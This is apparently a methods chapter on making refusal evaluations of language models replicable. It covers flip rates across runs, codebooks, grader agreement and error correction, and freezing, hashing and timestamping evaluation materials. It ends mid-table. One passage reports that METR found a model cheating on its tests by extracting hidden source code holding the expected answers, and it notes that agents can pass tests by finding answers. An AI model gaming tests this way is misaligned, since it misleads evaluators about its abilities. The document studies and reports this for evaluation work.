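One request for a copyrighted passage produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so its index is 10/20, or 0.50. A prompt whose responses all fall in one category has an index of 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fall in the same category. By this standard only 6.7 to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, so most of the prompts that changed category did so only occasionally. The index doesn't depend on which categories the other responses fall into. Sixteen refusals and four partial answers score the same as sixteen refusals and four full answers, though the difference would matter a great deal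 to a safety evaluator.

The range of 18 to 28% also combines responses generated at different temperatures, whereas a replication would normally keep the temperature fixed. The following percentages are the shares of prompts that changed category among the five responses at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
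| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average the share rises from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1. The mean index falls only from 0.977 to 0.942, because most prompts get the same category at any temperature.

For two of the models, Larsen also compared the texts at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Yet the category stayed the same for 94.9% of the prompts with Llama and 90.8% with Qwen. The category figures slightly understate the models' stability, because the grader sometimes gave identical texts different categories.

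Larsen's flip rates at temperature zero, 4.9 to 12.0%, are compatible with the 1.0 to 4.3% in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. That study compared pairs of runs, whereas Larsen looked for any change among five responses. With two categories, comparing two runs finds roughly 40 to 53% of the changes that comparing five finds, depending on how evenly the responses to each prompt are split, so Larsen's rates correspond to about 2 to 6% per pair. Larsen also used a third category, partial compliance, which adds flips. Across all 20 configurations, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance is counted as refusal, and to 17.8% if it is counted as compliance.

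Larsen assigned prompts to topics by searching for keywords and found that the unstable ones were concentrated in a few topics. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89.3% were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. Of the 118 requests about hacking, 22% were unstable, with a mean index of 0.862. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Larsen suggests that the models have no clear position on whether reproducing protected text is harmful. In an exploratory analysis, he found that prompts containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable.

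The exact percentages by topic are doubtful. By those percentages, the requests about misinformation, copyright and hacking would include about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total Larsen reports for any one model is about 125. The difference between topics is large enough that it is probably real despite the mismatch. If so, a set of deliberately borderline requests, like the 200 in the invented evaluation, will produce many more flips than a set of plainly harmful ones.

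All four of Larsen's models are small, and larger ones may be steadier. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran a general-knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures and called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten. Three models of roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters answered 87 to 99% of the questions consistently. Llama 3 8B Instruct did so for 79% at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1.

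### Why rates hold while prompts flip

Llama 3 8B Instruct answered only half of the questions consistently at temperature 1, but its accuracy barely changed from run to run because answers that switched from right to wrong were offset by others that switched from wrong to right. Its accuracy averaged 61.6% over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

Take two runs of the same n prompts with one output each. Let a be the number of prompts that change from "refuse" to another category, and b the number that change from another category to "refuse". Then

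flip rate = (a + b) / n

change in refusal rate = (b − a) / n

Twenty changes in each direction among 200 prompts give a flip rate of 20% and leave the refusal rate exactly where it was.

When nothing has changed between the runs, the number of prompts refused only in the first run tends to be similar to the number refused only in the second. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance that it refuses in the first run and not in the second is p(1 − p). The chance of the reverse is the same, (1 − p)p. This holds for every prompt, so the expected change in the refusal rate is zero.

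The flips rarely cancel exactly. If prompts flip independently, the difference b − a has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number of flips. In the invented evaluation, the less consistent model refuses 180 requests with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.8. Two single-output runs should differ on about 93 of the 200 requests (180 × 0.48 + 20 × 0.32). The square root of 93 is about 9.6, so the number of refusals typically changes by around 10, or 5 percentage points. A refusal rate of 62% would usually stay between 57% and 67%, even though nearly half the requests flip.

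Adding prompts makes the refusal rate steadier still. With four times as many prompts of the same kind, four times as many would flip, but the typical net change would only double, so the rate would move by about 2.4 points instead of 4.8. The percentage of prompts that flip would stay the same. An evaluator can therefore get a reliable rate from a large set of unreliable prompts, but adding prompts doesn't make the result for any one of them more reliable.

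Individual answers can change between runs much more than the overall score does, because the changes partly cancel out. In college mathematics, GPT-4o answered 44 of the 100 questions correctly in all ten runs, 12 in none, and the other 44 in only some. If it had missed all of those 44 in one run and got them all right in another, its scores would have been 44% and 88%. But the best and worst of ten runs differed by at most about 15% in any of the 80 combinations of model, task and prompt style that Atil and colleagues tested. If each of the 44 questions were an independent coin toss, the scores from ten runs would typically span about 10 points, so most of the spread could be chance.

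Flips don't cancel when they share a cause. If a server fault cuts off the outputs halfway through a run, many prompts may change category in the same direction. In the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B answered 98 to 99% of questions consistently, yet at two of the three temperatures its accuracy had a standard deviation of around 10 points. This may be a reporting error, but one failed run in ten could also produce that spread, because nine matching answers still count as consistent. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that its flips nearly cancelled, but describes this as a property of the conditions tested and "not a guarantee about others".

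A real change in behaviour also makes more flips go in one direction than the other. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that attaching a blank image to the 100 requests for Qwen3-VL-8B changed 32 of them from answered to refused and none from refused to answered. Counting flips in each direction gives information that neither the flip rate nor the change in the refusal rate provides alone. Sixteen flips each way and 32 flips one way have the same flip rate, but only the second result suggests that something other than chance has changed.

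## Defining the categories and fixing the grader

A change of grader can also cause flips that go mostly in one direction. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, grade the same 35,005 responses. In 2,520 cases Llama chose "refuse" and Claude chose another category, while the reverse happened 203 times. An evaluator who used Llama for one run and Claude for the next would report that the refusal rate had fallen from 87% to 80%, although the responses had not changed. That drop is about twice the largest change that any hosted model in *The Uncontrolled Variable* showed when the team collected its responses again.

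### Writing the codebook

Social scientists who sort large numbers of texts into categories write their rules down in a codebook. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how AI agents check their own code, gives each category an identifier, a name, a description, criteria for using it, criteria for not using it, and examples. For requests like the doctor's note, the core of a codebook might look like this:

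| Category | Assign it when the output | Do not assign it when the output |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines or redirects the user, and supplies nothing requested | Declines but then supplies a usable detail |
| Partly comply | Supplies some of what the user requested and leaves out the rest | Supplies everything and adds a warning |
| Comply | Supplies everything requested, with or without a warning | Leaves out a part that the user requested |
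| No answer | Is empty, unreadable, unrelated to the request, or cut off too early to classify | Avoids the request by pointing the user elsewhere |

The categories have to be exclusive and exhaustive, so that every output fits exactly one of them. The right-hand column prevents overlaps, and "no answer" catches whatever the other three miss. (The invented evaluation had no such outputs.)

Definitions that look alike can put the same output in different categories. Suppose a model writes the complete doctor's note and then warns that using it may be fraud. Under the codebook above, this is compliance. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) would classify it as a partial refusal, because its definition includes responses that comply but add a disclaimer. Larsen's "partial" category is for limited information with caveats, so the note might or might not fit.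 Two evaluators' "partial" rates may therefore count different kinds of response.

Grading also needs rules for technical failures, such as empty or truncated outputs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are empty and 620 are refusals, the refusal rate is 62% with the empty outputs in the total and 65% without them. Truncation affects some categories more than others. Larsen's cap of 512 tokens leaves ample room for a refusal but could cut off a long answer and make full compliance look partial. A workable rule is to grade a truncated output only if the missing text could not plausibly change its category. If the pilot produces many truncated outputs, the cap is too low.

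*Introducing HALC* (Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf, 2025) reviews evidence that people code manifest features, which are visible in the text, more reliably than latent ones, which need interpretation. Language models also do better on some kinds of category than others. "Names at least one item that the note should contain" is manifest, while "is harmful" is latent. Manifest criteria are usually better for replication, but they can miss what the evaluation is meant to measure. For example, an output might name three items that the note should contain and still be useless to a forger.

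Much of a codebook can go directly into the prompt of a language-model grader. Reich and colleagues point out that the definitions, instructions, examples and codes in a human codebook correspond closely to the context, instruction and output format of a good prompt. They also warn that a codebook people apply reliably may not work as well for a model. Larsen's grading prompt, as printed, names the three categories without defining them. This left "partial" open to interpretation, which may explain some of the disagreement between graders.

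### Piloting it with models and people

Before the main run, the evaluator tries the codebook on a few dozen outputs. Two graders sort them independently, and their disagreements show where the definitions are unclear. *Between the Commits* (2026) used two language models as the graders and added a clarifying note to the codebook wherever a disagreement recurred. Testing the codebook on the items that shaped it wouldn't be fair, because the revisions were made to suit them. The study therefore excluded the 166 items examined during development and measured agreement on the other 512.

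Using models alone is cheap, but Reich and colleagues warn that developing a codebook with a language model can favour categories that are easy to code over categories that capture the concept. For example, an evaluator might drop "partly comply" because the models' labels for it disagree, even though partial answers were the reason for the study.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, used human judgment as the standard. Two annotators independently coded 100 of 3,200 request–response pairs, chosen to cover different models and kinds of harm. They agreed every time on whether a response was full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, though with 100 pairs, a true disagreement rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result. The annotators then used the codebook's rules to settle their differences on finer features, and the researchers tested candidate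 graders against the resulting labels. Larsen's study has no human labels, so it can't show which of his two graders was closer to human judgment.

### Agreement beyond chance

Larsen's graders chose the same category for 89.1% of the responses. That sounds high, but both called most responses refusals, so they would often have agreed even if each had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, then

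κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Llama put 87.0% of the responses under "refuse", 7.4% under "partial" and 5.6% under "comply". Claude's shares were 80.4%, 11.3% and 8.3%. The chance that both pick the same category is the sum of the products:

p_e = 0.870 × 0.804 + 0.074 × 0.113 + 0.056 × 0.083 ≈ 0.71

Chance alone would therefore give about 71% agreement, so kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62. This means the graders achieved 62% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

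By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Here that term is too generous for compliance, the category that matters most in a safety evaluation. Claude classified 2,915 responses as compliance. Llama gave the same label to only 1,417 of them (49%) and classified 940 as refusals.

Kappa also depends on how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) had other language models regrade 100 answers and found raw agreement of 89 to 94%, with kappa between 0.78 and 0.88, which implies chance agreement of only about 50%. Raw agreement of 89% corresponds to a kappa of 0.78 there but 0.62 in Larsen's study. It is best to publish the full table of both graders' verdicts, so that readers can calculate either measure and see which categories the graders disagree on.

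A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement among more than two graders. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* used it to decide when to stop revising the codebook. Choosing the kappa threshold before the pilot seems wise, because otherwise researchers may be tempted to stop at whatever value the last round produced.

### How fine the categories should be

Evaluations with broad categories are easy to replicate but provide little information. At the extreme, an evaluation whose only category was "produced some text" would replicate almost perfectly but show nothing about the model's behaviour.

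In the invented evaluation, 14% of outputs partly comply. Counting them as compliance gives a compliance rate of 38%, while counting them as refusals gives a compliance rate of 24% and a refusal rate of 76%. Two evaluators with the same 1,000 outputs could therefore report compliance rates 14 points apart, and both would be right under their own definitions.

Merging categories reduced the number of flips in Larsen's study, as described earlier, but it doesn't always improve agreement between graders. Recalculating from his table of the two graders' verdicts gives:

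| Categories | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, partial, comply | 89.1% | 71.2% | 0.62 |
| Partial counted as comply | 92.2% | 72.5% | 0.72 |
| Partial counted as refuse | 94.2% | 87.0% | 0.55 |

Raw agreement rises with either merger, but counting partial answers as refusals lowers kappa, because over 90% of responses then fall into one category and the graders agree poorly on the rest. Someone who looked only at raw agreement would choose this merger for its 94.2%, even though the two graders are least consistent about compliance under it.

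Evaluators can avoid much of this trade-off by grading outputs into fine categories and reporting results in broader ones. They can merge fine categories later, but splitting a broad one means grading the outputs again. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* arranges its labels in layers, with the overall action on top and details such as whether a refusal is explicit or implicit below. A replication could then apply a strict tolerance to the top layer and report the details only as description. Evaluators have to fix the rule for merging in advance, since choosing it afterwards would let them pick the more flattering figure.

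### Categories for agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and these rarely match between two runs of the same task, so comparing every step would have the same problem as comparing exact text. Evaluators can instead define categories by the end state, such as whether the agent deleted a file or whether its code passes the tests. A program can often check the end state without the transcript.

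The end state doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent can pass the tests by fixing the code or by finding the answers, so an evaluator may also need categories for specified actions, such as opening a forbidden file. An agent can take several of these actions in one run, just as a transcript in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* can have several of the paper's six codes for faulty checking. It is therefore simplest to treat each action or code as a separate yes-or-no category with its own rate.

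How evaluators class such actions can change the headline result enormously. In June, METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software.

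| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, and the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest only because the rule for classing some of the runs changed. Discarding those runs is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A second evaluator who counted cheating differently could get an estimate that differs by a factor of 24, even with the same model, tasks and transcripts.

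### Freezing the grader

A language-model grader can vary from run to run, just like the model it grades. Tamba tested aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider used its default temperature of 1.0. For items near the boundary between pass and fail, the verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs, so a safety decision based on one such verdict could have been nearly random.

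Setting the temperature to zero reduced the grader's flips but didn't eliminate them. In the 690-call experiment, one or two of the seven borderline items stayed unstable even under forced greedy decoding. Because the items were borderline, these figures don't show how often the grader would flip on ordinary outputs. Tamba recommends publishing the scores together with how often the grader gives different verdicts on the same output.

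Larsen's data give a rough idea of the rate on a wider set. He looked at prompts for which a model had produced five identical responses at temperature zero, so any change of category must have come from the grader. Claude, grading at its default temperature, gave mixed labels to the responses for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%) and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B (5.8%). A grader's noise can therefore depend heavily on which model's outputs it is grading, so a check on one model may not hold for another.

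Evaluators can't always choose a lower temperature. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the services for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the setting. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the homework of 23 students five times with each of four OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, none of the grader's confidence labels changed between runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini required a temperature of at least 1, and 7.9% and 9.7% of their labels changed, respectively. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not fully explain the results.

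If an evaluator can't make a grader repeatable, they can run it several times and take the majority verdict. If the grader gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, independently in each run, the majority of five runs matches that verdict 94% of the time. When the grader is split 50–50 on an output, the majority is still equally likely to go either way. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which studied models that judge which of two answers is safer, also advises repeating and averaging. It adds that a changed vote may mean only that the two answers are about equally safe. Outputs that keep splitting the vote probably call for a human decision or a clearer rule in the codebook.

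A frozen grader includes the exact model version, the full prompt with its examples, the number of votes and every setting, including those left at their defaults. It also includes the parsing rule, which turns the grader's reply into a category. Larsen's parser took the first occurrence of "refuse", "partial" or "comply", ignoring case, so it would count a reply such as "The assistant did not comply: REFUSE" as compliance. Asking the grader for a single word and treating any other reply as a failed verdict would prevent this. The evaluator can hash the files that record these details with the other materials. A provider may still alter a hosted grader without renaming it, so an open-weight grader is easier to keep fixed.

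### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader that always repeats its verdicts may still get some of them wrong, and its errors don't usually cancel. Take "comply" as the category of interest. The grader's sensitivity, q_1, is the share of truly compliant outputs that it labels as compliant. Its specificity, q_0, is the share of all other outputs that it correctly labels as something else. If the true compliance rate is θ, the expected observed rate is

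p = q_1 θ + (1 − q_0)(1 − θ)

Suppose that 165 of 1,000 outputs truly comply, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly labels about 157 of the 165 as compliant, but it also mislabels about 84 of the other 835 as compliant, so the observed rate is 24% instead of 16.5%. More than a third of the outputs in the "comply" category are mislabelled. If a better grading prompt raises the specificity to 97%, the observed rate falls to 18%, and a reader who didn't know the prompt had changed would think the model had become safer.

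Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

θ = (p + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1)

With the original grader this is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or about 16.5%. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders, estimating q_1 and q_0 from a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the grader. With three or more categories, a table of error rates for every pair of categories replaces q_1 and q_0.

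The calibration set is finite, which adds uncertainty. If n is the number of graded outputs and the set contains m_1 compliant and m_0 other outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q_0(1 − q_0)/m_0 + θ² q_1(1 − q_1)/m_1] / (q_0 + q_1 − 1)²

If the 1,000 graded outputs are treated as independent and the calibration set has 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant outputs, the 95% interval in the example is 16.5% plus or minus 6.6 points. Ignoring the grader's errors would give 24% plus or minus 2.6 points, which doesn't contain the true value. About three quarters of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the estimate of specificity, because most outputs don't comply. Dividing the 200 labels by Lee and colleagues' rule, into about 164 non-compliant and 36 compliant outputs, would reduce the margin to about 5.7 points.

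This is still worse than ignoring the grader and having people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, which gives a margin of about 5.1 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers. For a fixed number of human labels, none of the seven graders they examined beat human labelling alone, though a grader did on an easier benchmark. A mediocre grader may therefore save no human work on a single estimate, but it becomes worthwhile when the same calibration set can serve many later runs.

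A calibration set can be reused when the share of compliant outputs changes, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if the grader's error rates, and therefore q_0 and q_1, stay the same. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from a standard benchmark. For one grader, the denominator q_0 + q_1 − 1 was 0.18 when it graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. Dividing by 0.18 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five. A correction that used one calibration for both models ranked the wrong model higher, with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends calibrating separately for each model, at least until the error rates are shown to be stable.

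The formula can also return an impossible negative rate when the observed rate is lower than the grader's expected rate of false positives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), whose grader had a specificity of 96.8%, sets the result to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. For rare behaviours, an evaluator would do better to have people check every output the grader flags and a sample of the rest.

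Grader errors distort a replication less when it uses the same model and the same grader. If the grader's error rates stay the same, the observed change between two runs equals the true change multiplied by q_0 + q_1 − 1. With the grader in the example, a true rise of 5 points would appear as a rise of 4.25. Because the errors shrink a difference without creating one, keeping the grader fixed allows a fair comparison even when both published rates are too high.

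### A repeatable grader can be wrong

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that stable labels aren't necessarily accurate. They also cite an audit of ten widely used benchmark test sets that found an average label error rate of at least 3.3%, so human labels aren't a perfect standard either.

Software tests are among the most repeatable graders, but they can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems drawn from real open-source projects. A model is given the code and a description of a bug and must write a fix, which hidden tests then pass or fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

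They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't named in the problem description, so valid fixes failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

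The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which is enough to matter when the best models score around 80%. Passing was also less informative than it seemed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that wasn't explicitly specified in the problem description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about this parameter from the project's release notes.

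Three experts independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but missed these flaws. Rerunning the tests on the same code would have repeated the wrong verdicts. Engineers found the flaws by studying the problems that a strong model kept failing. Similarly, someone evaluating refusals can have people read outputs from every category, starting with those where the grader's verdict is most surprising.

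## Freezing and hashing the materials

A repeat run is a fair test of the first only if everything around the model, not just the grader, stays the same. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments. The lower score came from ARC Prize's provider-neutral Standard harness, whose scores ARC Prize treats as like-for-like. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context during long tasks. Someone who tried to repeat the evaluation without knowing which harness was used could miss the original score by about 37 points.

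*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) defines a harness as everything around a fixed model that changes what it is scored on, such as prompts, reasoning switches, token budgets, retry rules and parsers.

### What to freeze

To freeze a file is to save its exact bytes before the run and leave them alone afterwards. An evaluator should freeze at least the following:

| Item | What to save |
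|---|---|
| User prompts | The final text of every request, after the software has filled in any blanks |
| System prompt | The standing instructions, including any that the software adds by itself |
| Chat template | The rule that joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and parameters of every tool the model may call |
| Few-shot examples | The solved examples shown before the question, in order |
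| Model and settings | Version, temperature, seed, top-k and top-p limits, reasoning setting |
| Output limit | The maximum number of tokens, and whether reasoning counts towards it |
| Retry rule | Which replies trigger another call, how many times, and which reply counts |
| Exclusion rule | Which outputs leave the total, and on what grounds |
| Software | Versions of the calling program, serving program and libraries |
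| Grader | Model version, prompt, number of votes, parsing rule |
| Analysis code | The program that turns categories into the published figures |

A setting that looks minor, such as the token limit, can determine most of a score. Xu and Chen gave Qwen3-14B 3,942 multiple-choice questions about ageing and survival, with a single token limit for its reasoning and answer combined. Their scorer could extract an answer from about 0.1% of the replies at 512 tokens and 34% at 1,536 tokens, and it counted the rest as wrong.

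A retry rule can distort the results as much. Suppose the calling program resends a request once whenever a reply contains no usable answer, and counts a refusal as such a reply. A refusal is then recorded only if the model refuses twice in a row. For the less consistent model in the invented evaluation, this lowers the expected refusal rate from 62% to (180 × 0.6² + 20 × 0.8²) / 200, or about 39%, even though the model and the prompts are unchanged.

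Settings that researchers did not choose also matter. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran the same models on the same coding tasks under different harnesses. One harness, Claude Code, sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text with each request as another, and each solved task cost 5 to 30 times as much at similar success rates. They also recorded the network traffic and found that a third harness turned on heavy reasoning by default in every ordinary request, which would not have appeared in a list of the settings they had chosen.

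Xu and Chen describe a worse case from an earlier project, in which the calling program had sent the model the correct answer to each question, disguised as one of the model's own previous replies. Rerunning the evaluation through the same program could not expose the error, because every call contained it. Audits of the inputs exposed it, as did comparing the number of tokens in each call with the number in the intended prompt. An evaluator therefore needs to freeze the text that actually reaches the model and have someone read it.

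### What a hash function guarantees

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, the digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a standard that NIST publishes, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. NIST's official test vector for it is the text "abc", with this digest (the spaces are only for legibility):

ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad

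Anyone can test a hashing program on a file that contains only those three bytes. Many text editors add a line break at the end of a file, which makes it four bytes long and changes its digest.

The same bytes always have the same SHA-256 digest. Two different files could share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody has published such a pair. With about 10^77 possible digests, a random search for one is hopeless. So if a file's digest matches the published one, the file is for practical purposes the one the evaluator hashed. Nobody can recover a file from its digest except by guessing the contents and checking the guess.

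A mismatch between digests shows only that the files differ. An extra space changes the digest as completely as a rewritten question does, so an evaluator who finds a mismatch has to compare the files to see what changed.

Authors often print only the beginning of a digest. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identifies some of its protocols by eight digits, and *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) identifies its frozen files by sixteen. Eight digits are enough to catch accidental changes, but they have only 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can find a different file that matches them. Matching an existing file is much harder with sixteen digits, but an author who planned ahead could still prepare two versions that share them, because a matching pair is likely to turn up after about five billion tries. Anyone who uses a digest as evidence should publish all 64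 digits.

### From prompts to a timestamped manifest

The whole procedure takes a few hours for a typical evaluation, most of it spent on the first two steps.

1. **Render the prompts.** Run the calling program with the model switched off and save every request exactly as the program would send it. For an open-weight model, this includes the chat template. A hosted provider applies its own template out of sight, so there the request itself is the most that an outsider can freeze. Some templates insert the current date, which has to be fixed or the digests will change every day.
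2. **Fix the encoding and line endings.** "é" takes two bytes in UTF-8 as a single character and three as an "e" followed by an accent, though it looks the same on screen. Windows programs often end a line with two bytes where others use one, and version-control software may convert between the two without asking. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used UTF-8 and single-byte line endings for almost every file, which is a sensible default.
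3. **Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file**, including the grader's prompt and the analysis code.
4. **Write the manifest**, a file with one line per item giving its path, size and digest, followed by the settings.
5. **Hash the manifest.** Changing any listed file changes its digest, and correcting the manifest to match changes the manifest's own digest. One 64-digit value therefore fixes all 200 prompts and everything else on the list.
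6. **Have a third party timestamp that value** before the first call to the model.
7. **Run the evaluation, then save and hash every raw output** before anyone grades it, and timestamp the list of output digests too.

In an agent evaluation, only the first request exists before the run, because each later request contains the results of earlier steps. The evaluator can freeze the tools and starting files in advance and hash each later request as the program sends it.

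The manifest in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template for step 4. The paper presents a tool that uses language models to list the ways a system could cause harm. For each run, the tool records its own version, the Python version, the model, temperature and seed, the digests of its main inputs, and the full command line. A separate log records the time, token counts, any error, and the digests of the prompt and response for every call.

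By default, this log contains the digests but not the text, to protect sensitive material. This is reasonable for the tool's users, but it would prevent category-level replication, because nobody can re-grade an output from its digest. An evaluator who can't publish the outputs should still keep them, perhaps with access restricted to auditors.

#### Timestamps and the order of events

Panossian timestamped the digests in two ways. A commercial authority signed each digest together with the time, under the RFC 3161 standard, and anyone can check the signature offline. A free service, OpenTimestamps, also collected the digests and anchored them in the Bitcoin blockchain, which neither Panossian nor the commercial authority controls. Both services receive only the digest, so the materials can stay private. Blockchain timestamps take longer to complete. When Panossian counted, 71 of 76 proofs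 had reached a block, and the other five dated from the same day.

Completing a pending OpenTimestamps proof rewrites the proof file, so if a manifest already lists that file, its digest no longer matches the one in the manifest. Panossian therefore completes only copies of the proof files.

A timestamp shows that the materials existed by a certain time, but someone could run an evaluation on Monday, keep the prompts that gave good results, timestamp them on Tuesday and claim to have started on Wednesday. To rule this out, the run has to depend on something nobody could have known when the timestamp was made.

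Panossian took that unknown from NIST's Randomness Beacon, which publishes a signed random number every minute. The study tested whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. It had 16 blocks, each with two slots, and one slot in each block received its text as labelled instructions while the other received ordinary prose. The sealed plan named one future beacon value. The timestamp on it reads 17:33 UTC on 7 August 2026, and NIST published the value at 19:28. The study's software then computed

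SHA-256(fixed label ‖ digest of the sealed plan ‖ beacon value)

where ‖ means joining the bytes end to end. The first 16 bits of the result decided which slot in each block received which format. The other bits set the order of the requests and the identifiers in them, so the final requests could not have existed before 19:28. The plan allowed no second draw. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because the author published the digest of the plan and NIST published the beacon value.

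Most evaluations of refusals don't assign prompts to conditions, but they could still use a randomness beacon to choose which prompts to run. An evaluator could freeze 1,000 prompts and then use a beacon value published later to select 200 of them, which would also prevent anyone from hand-picking the 200.

### Secret test items

Some test items must stay secret because a developer who has seen them could train a model on them. The evaluator can still prove later that the items did not change, using a procedure called commit and reveal. The evaluator publishes a digest of each item before the run (the commitment) and the item itself when secrecy no longer matters. Anyone can then hash the revealed item and check that the result matches the published digest.

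Publishing only hashes does not hide short entries. Suppose the evaluator commits to the expected category of each request, and the only options are "refuse", "partly comply" and "comply". A reader can learn every expected category by hashing the three labels and comparing the results with the published digests. Long prompts can be just as easy to guess if they come from a known template with one or two blanks.

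The remedy is a salt, a random string that the evaluator adds to the entry before hashing:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ item number ‖ label)

If the salt is 32 random bytes, a reader would have to guess it as well as the label, which is infeasible. The salt has to stay secret until the reveal, unlike the salts in password databases, which an attacker may be able to see. Each item needs its own salt, because otherwise revealing one item would let readers work out the labels of all the others.

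Xu and Chen had to exclude seven questions because the team had mistakenly uploaded lists of digests from which someone could have recovered the answers. This is possible whenever a digest is unsalted, the hashed text includes the answer, and the reader knows the rest of the text.

If the evaluator wants to reveal items one at a time, a Merkle tree keeps the commitment short. The software hashes the salted items, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one digest remains. To show that an item belonged to a set of 200, the evaluator publishes that item, its salt and at most eight digests. Panossian used the same structure to make a single value depend on every file from a stage of the study.

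Commit and reveal doesn't hide the items from the model's hosting provider, which receives them during the run. After that, their secrecy depends on the provider's data policy and conduct.

### Frozen protocols in 2026

Several research teams now freeze their plans in Git, a version-control system. A commit is a saved state of the files, and a tag is a name attached to one commit. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locks each round of its evaluation under a tag. The plan's header contains the plan's digest, which a program recomputes at every commit. The calculation presumably skips the line with the digest, since a file can't practically contain its own digest. Recent studies differ mainly in whom a reader has to trust for the date the plan was frozen.

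| Study | What has a published or logged digest | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and colleagues | Main inputs, every prompt and every response | The tool's own log |
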